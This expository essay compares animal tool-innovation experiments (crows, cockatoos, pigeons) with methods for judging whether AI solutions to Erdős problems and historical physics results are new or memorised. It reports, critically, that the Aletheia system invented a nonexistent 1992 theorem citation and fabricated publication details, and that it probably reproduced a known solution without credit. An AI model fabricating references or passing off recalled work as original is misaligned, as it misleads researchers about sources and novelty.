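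Rutz and colleagues accept that nobody can document a species' full repertoire before testing it. They suggest asking whether a performance might come from an existing habit, and adding a control for this. For Betty, they would have liked a task that did not require bending the wire. If she had bent it anyway, a routine would be the likelier explanation. If she had left it straight, she was probably responding to what the task required, although this would not show that she had invented the bending. Nobody reported Betty trying to bend the sticks, skewers and dowels she used in other experiments, but this is only weak evidence against a routine because those materials hardly bend.

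The 2016 finding adds a second explanation that fits the 2002 results about as well as the original one. Rutz and colleagues state explicitly that it does not show that Betty lacked understanding or could not invent.

Later work with Betty counts against the simplest version of that explanation. In *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools*, Weir and Kacelnik (2006) gave her aluminium strips, on which her earlier movements would not work. She quickly developed new ways of bending them. When the strip was already bent and she needed a straighter tool, she modified it appropriately in four of five trials. However, she did not behave as if she had a clear plan. In one trial, described in notes the University of Oxford group published with its videos, she probed seven times with the unmodified strip before straightening it. Rutz and colleagues add that two of their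 wild-caught crows also used several bending techniques, so some of this flexibility may also belong to the repertoire.

### Why rooks and cockatoos became stronger cases

After 2016, the better evidence for invented hooks was from birds with no known habit of making tools. Rooks, which are relatives of crows, live close to people and have been studied extensively, but nobody has seen them use foraging tools in the wild. In a 2009 experiment, four captive rooks first practised with ready-made hooks. Three then bent a working hook on their first test trial, and the other did so from its fourth. A University of Cambridge account suggests that the skill may be a by-product of general physical intelligence. However, rooks build nests from twigs and may bend the twigs as they build.

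Goffin's cockatoos nest in tree holes and build nothing from sticks. In *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues (2017) tested 13 captive-reared birds that had made straight stick tools but had never handled hooks or bendable materials. The birds could choose between string and a straight pipe cleaner. One group practised with ready-made tools between tests, and a control group did not. None made a hook on the first trial, but three eventually did, two of them consistently.

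The most informative bird was Moneypenny, from the control group. She first succeeded in her ninth session and became consistent from the sixteenth, without having handled a finished hook. Her slow start fits a bird that had to work the solution out, while Betty's and the rooks' quick success might reflect earlier experience with hooks. Moneypenny had also twisted the wire into hook-like shapes in seven of the eight sessions before her first success, so she may have found the solution largely by trial and error. All the birds had also watched an experimenter wrap the wire round a pen, to show them that wire keeps its shape and string does not, which was a fairly large hint in a test of whether they would think of bending wire.

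In a second task, four birds straightened a bent wire to push food out of a horizontal tube. This is less impressive because they mostly straightened the wire by forcing it into the tube.

Laumer and colleagues based their case partly on their group's failure to find tool use in more than 1,800 recordings of wild Goffin's cockatoos, or in 20 wild-caught birds. In 2020, *Play behaviour, not tool using, relates to brain mass* stated flatly that the species does not use tools in the wild. *Wild Goffin's cockatoos flexibly manufacture and use tool sets* (2021) then reported that two wild birds, held temporarily in captivity, had repeatedly made and used sets of tools, and that some free-ranging birds probably do so too. Nobody has reported wild cockatoos bending hooks, and a later review, *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, still finds that parrots lack the habits that might give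 crows a head start. Moneypenny's hook therefore remains a good candidate for an innovation. But researchers can easily miss a habit that only some members of a species have, as they did first with the crows and then with the cockatoos.

### Ten "unsolved" problems

In AI evaluation, the overlooked earlier solution is usually in a document. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician then at Columbia University, was browsing erdosproblems.com, a catalogue of 1,179 problems left by Paul Erdős. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, number 339 looked too easy to be unsolved. Sawhney asked ChatGPT about it, and it gave him a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

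The description of this work changed as it spread. *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (eWeek) recounts that Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, restated this as "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website, called that "a dramatic misrepresentation". *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) quotes Bloom's explanation that "open" on the site means only that he personally knows of no paper with a solution. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised.

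GPT-5 had done useful work, as Bloom also said. The mistake was to treat the label as evidence that no solution existed, when it meant only that one person had looked for a solution and not found one.

### Seven hundred open problems

Two months later, Google DeepMind gave the remaining open problems to Aletheia, a research system it had built on its Gemini Deep Think model. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of the results. Aletheia attempted 700 problems, and its built-in checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians judged 12 of those ambiguous and graded the other 200, finding 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct.

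Only 13 of the 63 answers addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 relied on an error in the wording or an unintended sense of a technical term, which often made the problem trivial. An evaluator should check for this before looking for precedents, because there is little point in finding out who first solved a problem that Erdős didn't mean to pose.

Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 into four classes:

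| Class | What it means | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia found what seems to be the first correct solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | It found what seems to be the first solution to one part of a problem | 654, 935, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | It produced a solution, and people later found one in the literature | 397, 659, 1089 |
| Literature identification | It reported that the literature already contained a solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

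The first two classes contain the five results that seemed new, down from nine at one stage. The count fell because of what the team learned from the literature and outside experts, not because anyone found mathematical errors. Feng and colleagues call this checking the longest and hardest step of the project.

Problem 397 shows how close a precedent can be. It concerns central binomial coefficients, the middle numbers in the even rows of Pascal's triangle (2, 6, 20, 70 and so on). Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether a product of some of these numbers can equal a product of different ones in only finitely many ways. Aletheia found a method that produces infinitely many. If C(n) is the nth number in the list, the smallest case it produces is C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). The two sides are equal because C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), and 20 × 70 × 3.96 and 6 × 924 are both 5,544.

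Another team then got the same answer from GPT-5.2 Pro and a system called Aristotle. Somebody later noticed that the problem was essentially the same as one from a 2012 test for selecting China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. Someone discussing the Chinese problem on a forum had complained that it was too easy.

Aletheia may have worked this out itself or seen the solution in training. The researchers read the logs of its reasoning and saw no sign that it had copied the published solutions to the three "rediscovered" problems during the session. But the logs don't record what the model learned in training. Feng and colleagues call the danger of a model reproducing knowledge from its training without crediting the source "subconscious plagiarism". They think this very likely happened with problem 1089, which a remark in a 1981 paper had settled. Aletheia never opened that paper,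 but its reasoning repeatedly mentioned the sequel, which has almost the same title and authors.

Calling this "independent rediscovery" therefore goes beyond the evidence. The answer was correct and a precedent exists, but nobody knows whether the model had seen that precedent. If it had, it may have memorised the solution; otherwise, the solution was new to the model.

Feng and colleagues say that none of the five remaining solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that the solution to 652 follows immediately from published results. They consider it quite plausible that people had found all the apparently new solutions years earlier and not thought them worth publishing. Their best candidate for a new result is the solution to 1051, because they could find no human argument that had directly inspired it. These figures describe a system from December 2025, and current models are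 much stronger. But stronger models produce more answers to check without making precedents easier to find.

### Where to look

A search should cover the method as well as the result. Kevin Barreto, one of Feng's co-authors, helped obtain GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to four other Erdős problems and stresses that they closely follow earlier human arguments. Three seem to draw on work by Carl Pomerance, and the fourth resembles an informal argument that a user had posted in the website's comments. A search for only the finished theorems could have missed these earlier arguments.

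It also helps to restate the solution in different terms and to look for more general results that contain it. In problem 1089, Erdős asked how many points guarantee at least *n* different distances between them. The 1981 paper is about how many points a set can have if there are at most *s* different distances between them. These questions are equivalent because, when *s* = *n* − 1, the answer to the first is always one more than the answer to the second, but the titles and keywords have little in common. Problem 333 followed from a theorem that Erdős had published with Donald Newman before the question appeared in print.

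Language models are now good at this kind of search, as the October episode showed. A sensible procedure is to give a fresh copy of a model the finished solution and ask where the idea comes from. Someone then has to read the references, because they can be wrong. Aletheia cited a 1992 theorem in its answer to Problem 652 that the researchers could not find anywhere, and it invented publication details for an unpublished paper in its answer to Problem 1105.

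Experts know things that no database holds, such as which results everyone in a field regards as obvious, but they also forget things. The First Proof team had tried its ten unpublished questions on language models beforehand to make sure that no answers had leaked. Scientific American reports that a partial proof for one question soon turned up in an archived copy of the personal website of Martin Hairer, the mathematician who had set that question.

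The evaluator also needs a cut-off date for the search. The search should run up to the day the model gave its solution if the evaluator wants to know whether the solution was new to the world. If the question is whether the model could have memorised it, the search should stop where the training data ends, or on the day of the test if the model could use the web.

### Searching the training data

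For a few models, evaluators can search the training text directly. Infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2024, does this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to one another in the list, and the program can find them by repeatedly halving it, which takes about 43 halvings for five trillion tokens.

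OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool from the Allen Institute for AI, builds on this method. It takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public, and finds long passages that also occur word for word in that data. It favours passages unlikely to match by chance and shows the user the training documents that contain them. Infini-gram mini, also from 2025, compresses the index to less than half the size of the text, which makes much larger collections searchable.

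A match proves that the text was available in training, but not that the model relied on it, because a stock phrase can occur in thousands of documents and two people can independently write the same short proof. A long match containing an unusual construction is much stronger evidence that it did.

A failure to find a match is weaker evidence, because these tools look for exact wording. They miss translations and paraphrases, and they work especially badly on mathematics, where the same expression can be written in different ways. One author may write a central binomial coefficient with a binomial symbol and another as (2n)!/(n!)², and a search for one will miss the other. An evaluator can instead use semantic search, in which a model turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. This can find paraphrases, but it also returns many passages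 that are only on the same topic, so someone who understands the solution has to read them.

The larger obstacle is that the developers of the strongest models do not publish their training data. Outsiders can search public collections of web text instead. A match makes exposure likely, but finding none does not rule it out, because the search does not cover licensed books, private data, practice problems from reinforcement learning, or text written by other models. Even insiders may not be able to tell whether a model has seen a solution. Feng and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, say that solutions could have leaked into pretraining or later training in ways they could not detect.

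### How much a fruitless search proves

One genuine match shows that a solution already existed, but an empty search only makes a precedent less likely. For example, if 50 of 100 solutions have a precedent and a search finds 80% of precedents, it will find 40 and miss 10. It will also find nothing for the 50 solutions that have no precedent. A precedent therefore exists for 10 of the 60 solutions whose searches came back empty, or about 17%.

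If *p* is the probability of a precedent before the search and *s* is the share of precedents that the search finds, the probability after a fruitless search is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*). The table gives the result for several starting values.

| Probability before the search | Search finds 50% | Search finds 80% | Search finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
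| 90% | 82% | 64% | 31% |

The starting probability that a solution already existed matters as much as the quality of the search. For neglected problems like those in the Erdős catalogue, 50% is reasonable, given that four of Aletheia's nine apparently new results did not hold up when checked. The probability should start higher for an easy solution to an obscure problem, because someone has probably noticed it before. It should start much lower for a famous problem, because specialists would have heard of a solution. Even then, the key idea may come from another field.

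Repeating the search helps little unless the second search looks in different places. Suppose the first search finds 80% of precedents and returns nothing for 60 solutions, 10 of which do have precedents. If the second search also finds 80%, it catches eight of those 10, and two of the 52 solutions still thought to be new (about 4%) have precedents that both searches missed. If it uses the same databases and keywords and catches only two, the figure is eight of 58, or about 14%.

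Evaluators rarely know what share of precedents their search finds, but they can estimate it. They can include some solutions whose obscure precedents they already know, and count how many of those precedents the searchers find. Another method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many of them are in a second catch. Suppose two teams check the same batch of solutions separately. One finds precedents for eight solutions and the other for six, including four of the first team's eight. Since the second team found half of the first team's eight, it probably finds about half of all precedents. Its six would then be about half the total, so about 12 solutions have precedents, and the teams have found 10 of them between them. The true total is probably higher, because both teams are likely to miss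 a precedent that is only a passing remark in a forgotten paper.

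## Testing solvers whose past experience is known

A solution may have a precedent that the solver never encountered. Biologists can often determine what an animal has encountered by controlling its experience from the start. If an animal produces a behaviour it has never had a chance to see, it cannot have copied that behaviour.

### Crows raised by hand

In 2005, a University of Oxford team first reported the classic study, which tested New Caledonian crows, Betty's species. The researchers hand-reared four captive-bred chicks (Kenward 2006). Two regularly watched their human foster parent get food with twigs, and the other two never saw anyone use a tool. All four began using twigs to reach food at similar ages. Milius reports in Science News that the two without demonstrations were as competent as the others.

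Young crows can use a tool without first seeing one used. Two untutored birds are enough to show that this can happen, but too few to show that watching makes no difference, because a modest benefit would be undetectable in groups of two.

The result doesn't make the crows inventors either. Benjamin Kenward told Milius that it revealed "an inherited predisposition to manufacture tools". *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* gives the usual reasoning that a behaviour is probably inherited if it appears at a particular age across a species, even in animals raised apart from their own kind. Galápagos woodpecker finches also develop stick tool use this way, as do Hawaiian crows, which now survive only in captivity. Rutz and his co-authors report that juvenile Hawaiian crows become able to use tools without training or help from adults, and that the whole species has this ability.

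Removing every example to copy therefore shows whether animals copied a behaviour, but not whether they inherited or invented it. A behaviour can also be partly inherited and partly invented. New Caledonian crows may inherit only a tendency to push objects into holes, perhaps from ancestors that hid food there, and learn the rest for themselves. How many animals succeed, and when, gives some indication of whether a behaviour is inherited. All four crows succeeded at similar ages, which suggests inheritance. Only a few of the Goffin's cockatoos made hooks, and none did at first, which looks more like individual learning.

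### Latent solutions

A baseline test applies the same logic to animals that are already grown. The experimenter finds animals that have had no chance to learn a solution from others, gives them the materials and waits. Claudio Tennie and colleagues use such tests to support their "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, which holds that any normal member of a species can work out many tool behaviours alone. On this view, each animal reinvents the behaviour. Others influence it only by drawing its attention to a place or an object, which makes the behaviour more common without passing on the actions.

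*Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* (Bandini and Tennie, 2020) collects the supporting cases, in which individual apes found solutions that were new to them but not to apes in general. In one experiment, two captive chimpanzees in separate groups each started scooping with a tool in the same way as wild chimpanzees do. In another, three chimpanzees in three different groups used sticks to pound at food. A young female bonobo made a tool and fished successfully from an artificial termite mound the first time it was baited.

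The results for nut-cracking were less clear. One captive chimpanzee cracked nuts with stones before any demonstration, and another tried the right movements without success. The rest of the group learned only after demonstrations.

Other researchers think that apes need to copy at least some of their tool use. They can cite a study of wild chimpanzees that had begun soaking up water with moss. Its statistical model attributed 85% of the observed cases to social transmission, and estimated that each sight of a moss-user raised a novice's learning rate about fifteenfold. This is strong evidence that watching matters, but weaker evidence of copying, because a chimpanzee that sees another with wet moss may just become interested in moss. The two groups are partly answering different questions, one about how a behaviour spreads and the other about where its form comes from.

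The 2020 review can't show how often baseline tests fail, because Bandini and Tennie searched for cases where behaviour had appeared spontaneously. A failed test is also hard to interpret. If a quarter of all chimpanzees could find a solution, ten naive animals would still all miss it about 6% of the time (0.75^10).

The best contrary case again comes from New Caledonian crows, which in some areas cut stepped, tapering tools from the barbed leaves of pandanus trees. Captive adults that were skilled with sticks but had never made pandanus tools did not start making them when researchers gave them the leaves. Juveniles that make these tools have at least one parent that does. Holzhaider, Hunt and Gray, in *Social learning in New Caledonian crows*, found that wild juveniles took more than a year to reach adult skill. They also argue that the distribution of the three pandanus designs, which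 does not match differences in habitat, suggests that crows have improved the designs over generations.

Yet Milius reports that one of the untutored hand-raised crows made a crude leaf tool. The University of Oxford's *Natural-born tool makers* describes how a hand-raised bird called Corbeau, at 126 days old, cut into a pandanus leaf and tore off a strip. He carried the strip to the crevices but did not use it. Tearing strips may therefore be a latent solution, while the stepped design may depend on other crows. The adults could also have failed because of their age, or because they had sticks that worked well enough.

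### Language models with a cut-off date

As with hand-raising an animal, a developer who wants to control a model's past experience has to start with a new one, trained only on text from before a chosen date. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested training a model on text up to 1911 and testing whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a similar attempt by Michael Hla, an independent researcher. Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and presented it with findings such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model occasionally came close, once proposing that light breaks up into many independent pulses, but it mostly failed, imitating the language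 of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

Even the near miss is hard to credit to the model. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, one of the versions Hla released, the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", so Hla also built a stricter one. The physics models started from *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, whose card lists extra training on physics texts from before 1905. Those texts could cover energy quanta, which Max Planck introduced in December 1900. At least one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, also went through reinforcement learning on experimental results that contradict older physics, so it had practiced on problems similar to those in the test.

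Prompts can also give away part of the answer. Hla gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, in which a passenger cannot tell gravity from acceleration, but thinking of the lift was a large part of Einstein's achievement. Evaluators who know the answer will find it difficult to describe the problem without giving such clues, so they should at least publish every prompt and try versions without the key clue.

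The largest of these models described so far is talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Its developers filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Very little later text is enough to cause this. If one token in 100,000 came from later documents, the training data would have included 2.6 million such tokens, or roughly 25 books.

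Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, looked for leaks more thoroughly. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens ending in 1913. They first measured the probability that each of several models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-off, while a modern model showed no such drop. This suggests that the old training text is largely free of later material, but an average can hide a few leaked facts, so they also asked each model to explain 1,744 of the events. The table gives the share of these events for which each model supplied correct information that was not already in the question, using the chat-tuned version where there was one.

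| Model | Text ends | Events recalled from before the cut-off | Events recalled from after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The low numbers on the right partly reflect poor recall. TypewriterLM recalled only about a fifth of the events that its books could legitimately have covered. If it recalls leaked events equally well, its text covered about 3% of the later events (0.6 divided by 20.3). The same calculation gives 1.7% for talkie. These estimates are rough, based on about seven leaked events for TypewriterLM and nine for talkie. Because poor recall can hide leaks, an evaluator should always report the recall rate beside the leak rate, and a clean result from TimeCapsuleLLM is almost no evidence that its text is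 free of leaks.

Because Luo and colleagues had the whole corpus, they could trace leaks of later facts to their source. Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 reached TypewriterLM through long-running serials, which the library had dated by each series' first year. Modern introductions, footnotes and library stamps cause similar problems, and some newer transcription software inserts modern facts into old pages. Although nobody can search or rerun Betty's early life, an evaluator who gets an impressive answer from a model like this can search its corpus for the idea, remove anything suspicious and retrain the model.

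Leaks also occur when developers train the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to generate practice chats, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues more strictly limited the answers in their practice examples, taking them from old documents and allowing only words from the source passage and common function words such as "the". As a result, their model follows instructions less well than talkie.

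*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that text written after the cut-off can leak information about an outcome even if the test question never appears in it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a check that splits the model's written reasoning into single claims, estimates the earliest date at which people knew or could have derived each one, and flags those dated after the cut-off. The check suits forecasts better than discoveries. If physicists could have derived relativity from what they knew in 1904, a correct statement of relativity passes a check with a 1904 cut-off whether the model derived it or remembered it. Incidental details, such as a particle's later name or a measurement that nobody had yet made, are better evidence that the model remembered the discovery.

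Training models well on old text takes a lot of resources. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70%. Even the fairly small *GPT-1905*, with 3.29 billion weights, needed 64 high-end processors.

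Talkie's failures could also come from poor transcription or its small size, so Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did worse than its twin on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The twin serves the same purpose as the coached crows. If it also fails a task that Talkie fails, lack of exposure is probably not the reason.

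The most interesting talkie result concerns programming, which people could not have read about in 1930. The team showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a few problems, always with single-line programs or small changes to the examples, such as turning an encoder into a decoder by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. The result is modest and performance improved slowly with scale, but the general leaks in the corpus are unlikely to explain it.

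### Hiding or removing a result

Training a frontier model on only old text is infeasible, so some researchers try to hide the answer from a model whose training data already contains it. The simplest way is to change the names. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates landmark discoveries as puzzles without the vocabulary of their fields. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how this approach can fail. In its experiment, a 20-billion-weight model was given pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the known facts. It was right in 87% of 60 trials when the names were present and 48% when they had been replaced, with chance at 50%. But even with the names replaced, it got relativity right every time, apparently because it recognised the equations. When relativity was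 excluded, replacing the names lowered accuracy from 83% to 35%.

The paper concludes that the model behaved as though it was recalling rather than judging, which may be too strong. Two of the five episodes were constructed controls, and accuracy on those also fell after renaming, from 83% to 25%. The model presumably had no history of these controls to recall, so renaming probably also removed information a solver could use to reason.

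Another option is to stop the model from looking up later work. *IdeaScientist* (2026) limited its system's literature searches to papers from before 2026 and used later papers as targets. To check whether the models already knew the targets, it gave each of five models the titles of ten targets and asked what the papers contained. None of the models reliably recalled the contents. But if a model knew one target in ten, a random sample of ten would include none of the targets it knew 35% of the time, and a model can know an idea without recognising the paper's title. The paper sensibly describes its results as performance under a search cut-off, not as proof that the models had never seen the targets.

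*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes testing models with unlearning, which is further training intended to make a model lose particular information, usually for privacy or safety. The evaluator would remove a result and the knowledge that directly supports it, then ask the model to derive the result again from the axioms and tools it still has. If the model succeeds, it is less likely to have retrieved the result from memory.

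It is hard to decide how much to remove. Suppose the target is Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A model that has lost the theorem but still knows that there is always a prime between *n* and 2*n* (for any whole number *n* above 1) can recover it in one step. The evaluator therefore has to remove that fact too, along with every other result about primes that implies the theorem. But if the evaluator also removes the idea that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, the model cannot follow Euclid's proof, and its failure is uninformative.

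Unlearning may also suppress an answer without erasing it. To check for remnants, an evaluator can ask for the result in other languages, ask about its consequences, or briefly retrain the model on related facts and see whether the result returns. To estimate how much general damage the procedure does, the evaluator can remove an unrelated result of similar size from a second copy of the model.

This approach costs far less than training from scratch, and the tested model keeps nearly all its abilities. If the removal worked, a success is therefore more relevant to frontier AI than one from talkie. But unlearning requires access to the weights, so outsiders can try it only on open-weight models, and the test's value depends on the unlearning method leaving behind no knowledge that would help with the task.

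### Small models with fully known data

Researchers can control a model's past experience most cleanly by generating all its training data, much as experimenters have given pigeons chosen training histories. Zhang describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues, who gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would arrive at the law of gravity. The model learned something, but it produced different laws of gravity for different systems, all of them wrong.

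Simulated orbits contain no text about Newton, but the evaluator's choices can still leak parts of the solution. Data expressed as masses, distances and forces already contain much of Newton's framing of the problem, unlike data that give only positions over time. Solutions can also leak through test systems that nearly duplicate the training systems, which the evaluator can detect by measuring how close each test case is to its nearest training example. Small models also take little enough computing power that the evaluator can train them repeatedly, leaving out one ingredient of their experience each time.

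A clean success by such a model shows that a learner of this general kind can reach the result without meeting it first, and a much stronger model probably could too. It does not show that a particular frontier model did so, just as the hand-raised crows don't show how any one wild crow learned to use sticks. Failure is weaker evidence about frontier models, because the small model may have lacked the capacity or the background knowledge. Date-limited models have the same weakness, and more text will only partly fix it. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

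*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests testing strong models directly by building artificial worlds with hidden laws and seeing whether an AI system can invent a simple theory of them. Prior exposure to physics would not help a model with the particular law, though it may help a great deal with the type of law. For example, a world where gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square would be a poor choice, because a model could take Newton's law and change the exponent.

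## Separating recombined skills from further invention

A solver may have encountered every part of a solution without having encountered the whole. It then only has to combine those parts, which is recombination. If it lacks a part, it also has to come up with that part, which is further invention. Experimenters can tell the two apart by teaching different parts to different solvers and then giving them all the same problem.

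### Eleven pigeons and a toy banana

The best-known experiment of this kind borrowed a problem that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler set chimpanzees in the 1910s. Köhler put a banana out of reach and left a wooden crate on the floor, about 2.5 m from the spot beneath the banana. All six chimpanzees jumped for the banana and failed. One then paced for several minutes, suddenly moved the crate close to the banana, sprang up and tore the fruit down. Köhler took such sudden, smooth solutions as evidence of insight rather than trial and error.

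But as Cook and Fowler point out in *"Insight" in pigeons* (2013), little is known about what these chimpanzees had already done with boxes. In 1945 the psychologist Herbert Birch showed how much such experience can matter. He gave six young chimpanzees a stick and food that they could get only by raking it in. Two succeeded at first, and one of them already used sticks regularly. After three days of playing with sticks, all six solved the problem within about 20 seconds. Nobody had taught them to rake, but they had presumably learned through play what a stick can do beyond arm's reach.

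Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, went further and chose each animal's relevant experience. They used pigeons because pigeons do not normally push objects towards targets or climb on them to reach things. In the full course of training, a bird earned grain for pushing a small cardboard box towards a green spot placed at random around the edge of the chamber. When the spot was absent, the researchers withheld the grain until the bird stopped pushing. Separately, the bird learned to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana hanging above it. Finally, the researchers left the bird alone with the banana out of reach until it stopped jumping and flying at the banana.

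In the test, the banana hung 41 cm above the floor, the box stood elsewhere, and there was no green spot. No bird had ever earned food for pushing the box in any direction while the banana was there. The eleven birds had five different kinds of training.

| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Directed pushing, climbing and pecking; jumping extinguished | 4 | Three solved it in roughly 1–2 minutes, the fourth in 24 |
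| Directed pushing, climbing and pecking; jumping not extinguished | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved it at about 7 minutes |
| Aimless pushing, climbing and pecking | 2 | Pushed the box all over the chamber; one solved it after more than 14 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking, no pushing | 2 | Neither pushed the box |
| Pecking only | 2 | Neither reached the banana, although the box was already under it |

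The time for the fast birds comes from *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987). Each bird first looked back and forth between the banana and the box. It then rather suddenly began pushing the box towards the banana, corrected its course on the way, stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. The slow bird worked under 1,000 watts of film lighting. When the researchers turned the lights down after 20 minutes, it needed just under four more minutes.

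### Insight or joined-up training

Epstein and colleagues tentatively explain the solution without appealing to insight. At first the banana and the box prompt competing habits, so the bird looks confused. It soon loses interest in the banana, because jumping at it has never worked, and turns to the box. Having the box straight ahead closely resembles the situation in which pushing had been rewarded, so the bird pushes. This brings the box under the banana, the situation in which climbing and pecking had been rewarded. The bird has thus produced the cue for its own next action, a process the researchers call automatic chaining.

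The account is weakest on why the birds pushed towards the banana, when they had only ever pushed towards a green spot. Birds that could push towards the spot pushed towards the banana only after they had learned to peck it. A history of reward apparently made the banana a target, but the switch from spot to banana was the only part of the performance that nobody had trained, and the researchers said they were still investigating it.

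They call the successful performances "genuinely novel". This seems right for the individual birds, since the full sequence had never occurred in training. Their success on the first try also rules out slow learning of the whole sequence. Epstein's letter *Pigeons, canaries and problem-solving* (1984) contrasts the pigeons with a canary that needed 25 rewarded trials before it could move its box smoothly into place.

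The pigeons' solutions were also sudden, direct and continuous, so they met Köhler's criteria for insight. The better conclusion is that these criteria cannot distinguish insight from separately trained skills that happen to connect, rather than that pigeons have insight. Someone who saw only the film of a successful bird could not tell which of the two produced the solution, and neither could someone who saw only a language model suddenly arrive at an answer.

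Later experiments required birds to combine more skills. Epstein reports that a bird with three separately trained skills solved the banana problem in under a minute, though not in an especially insightful way. Another bird, trained in four skills, had to open a door to reach the box and took 237 seconds to solve the problem. Unlike the 1984 climbers, this bird had never seen a box under a banana, and it pushed the box back and forth near the right place for more than 50 seconds before climbing. Epstein tested four skills only once, with this bird.

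Cook and Fowler repeated the original test with two pigeons. The first pushed the box around for 20 minutes without solving the problem, because the researchers had not extinguished pushing when there was no target. After six sessions of corrected training, it succeeded in 128 seconds. The second had the corrected training from the start and solved the problem in 166 seconds. The first bird could already push a box to a target but had never had to learn to stop there. An evaluator who records only that a solver "has the skill" would miss this difference.

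Their second experiment tested whether the birds understood what the box was for. The pigeons had been rewarded equally for pushing two boxes in practice, but one box had a funnel and blunt metal points on top, so a pigeon could not stand on it. A bird that understood the problem should have ignored this useless box. The pigeon that had previously taken 166 seconds pushed both boxes around and failed twice. Another had reached the banana in 24 seconds when only the useful box was present. With both boxes present, it succeeded in all three of its tests, but in one it pushed the useless box 302 cm and the useful one 183 cm.

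These results favour chaining over understanding, at least in pigeons. But they come from very few birds, and neither had practised standing on the useful box, so each would have had to judge its use by sight.

### The two-by-two design

Leaving out the jumping and counting aimless pushing as untaught, the 1984 results fit into four cells.

| | Climbing taught | Climbing not taught |
|---|---|---|
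| **Directed pushing taught** | 5 of 5 solved it | No birds |
| **Directed pushing not taught** | 1 of 4 solved it | 0 of 2 solved it |

Memorisation, recombination and further invention predict different patterns across such a table.

| How the solver works | Both skills taught | One taught | Neither taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation, and it has met the whole solution | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
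| Memorisation, and it has not | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Recombination | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Further invention | Succeeds | Sometimes succeeds | Sometimes succeeds, probably less often |

Success by a solver that was taught both skills is therefore uninformative by itself, because success is expected in three of the four rows. Evidence for further invention has to come from solvers that lack at least one of the skills.

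The pigeon results fit recombination best. Of the nine birds that could climb, six solved the problem, including all five that had learned directed pushing. If directed pushing made no difference, all five would be among the six solvers by chance about 5% of the time (4 in 84). The sixth solver had not learned directed pushing, but its success is not strong evidence of invention, since a bird that pushes a box around for long enough will eventually leave it near the banana. No bird had learned directed pushing but not climbing, so the results can't show whether a bird that knew how to push would have discovered climbing.

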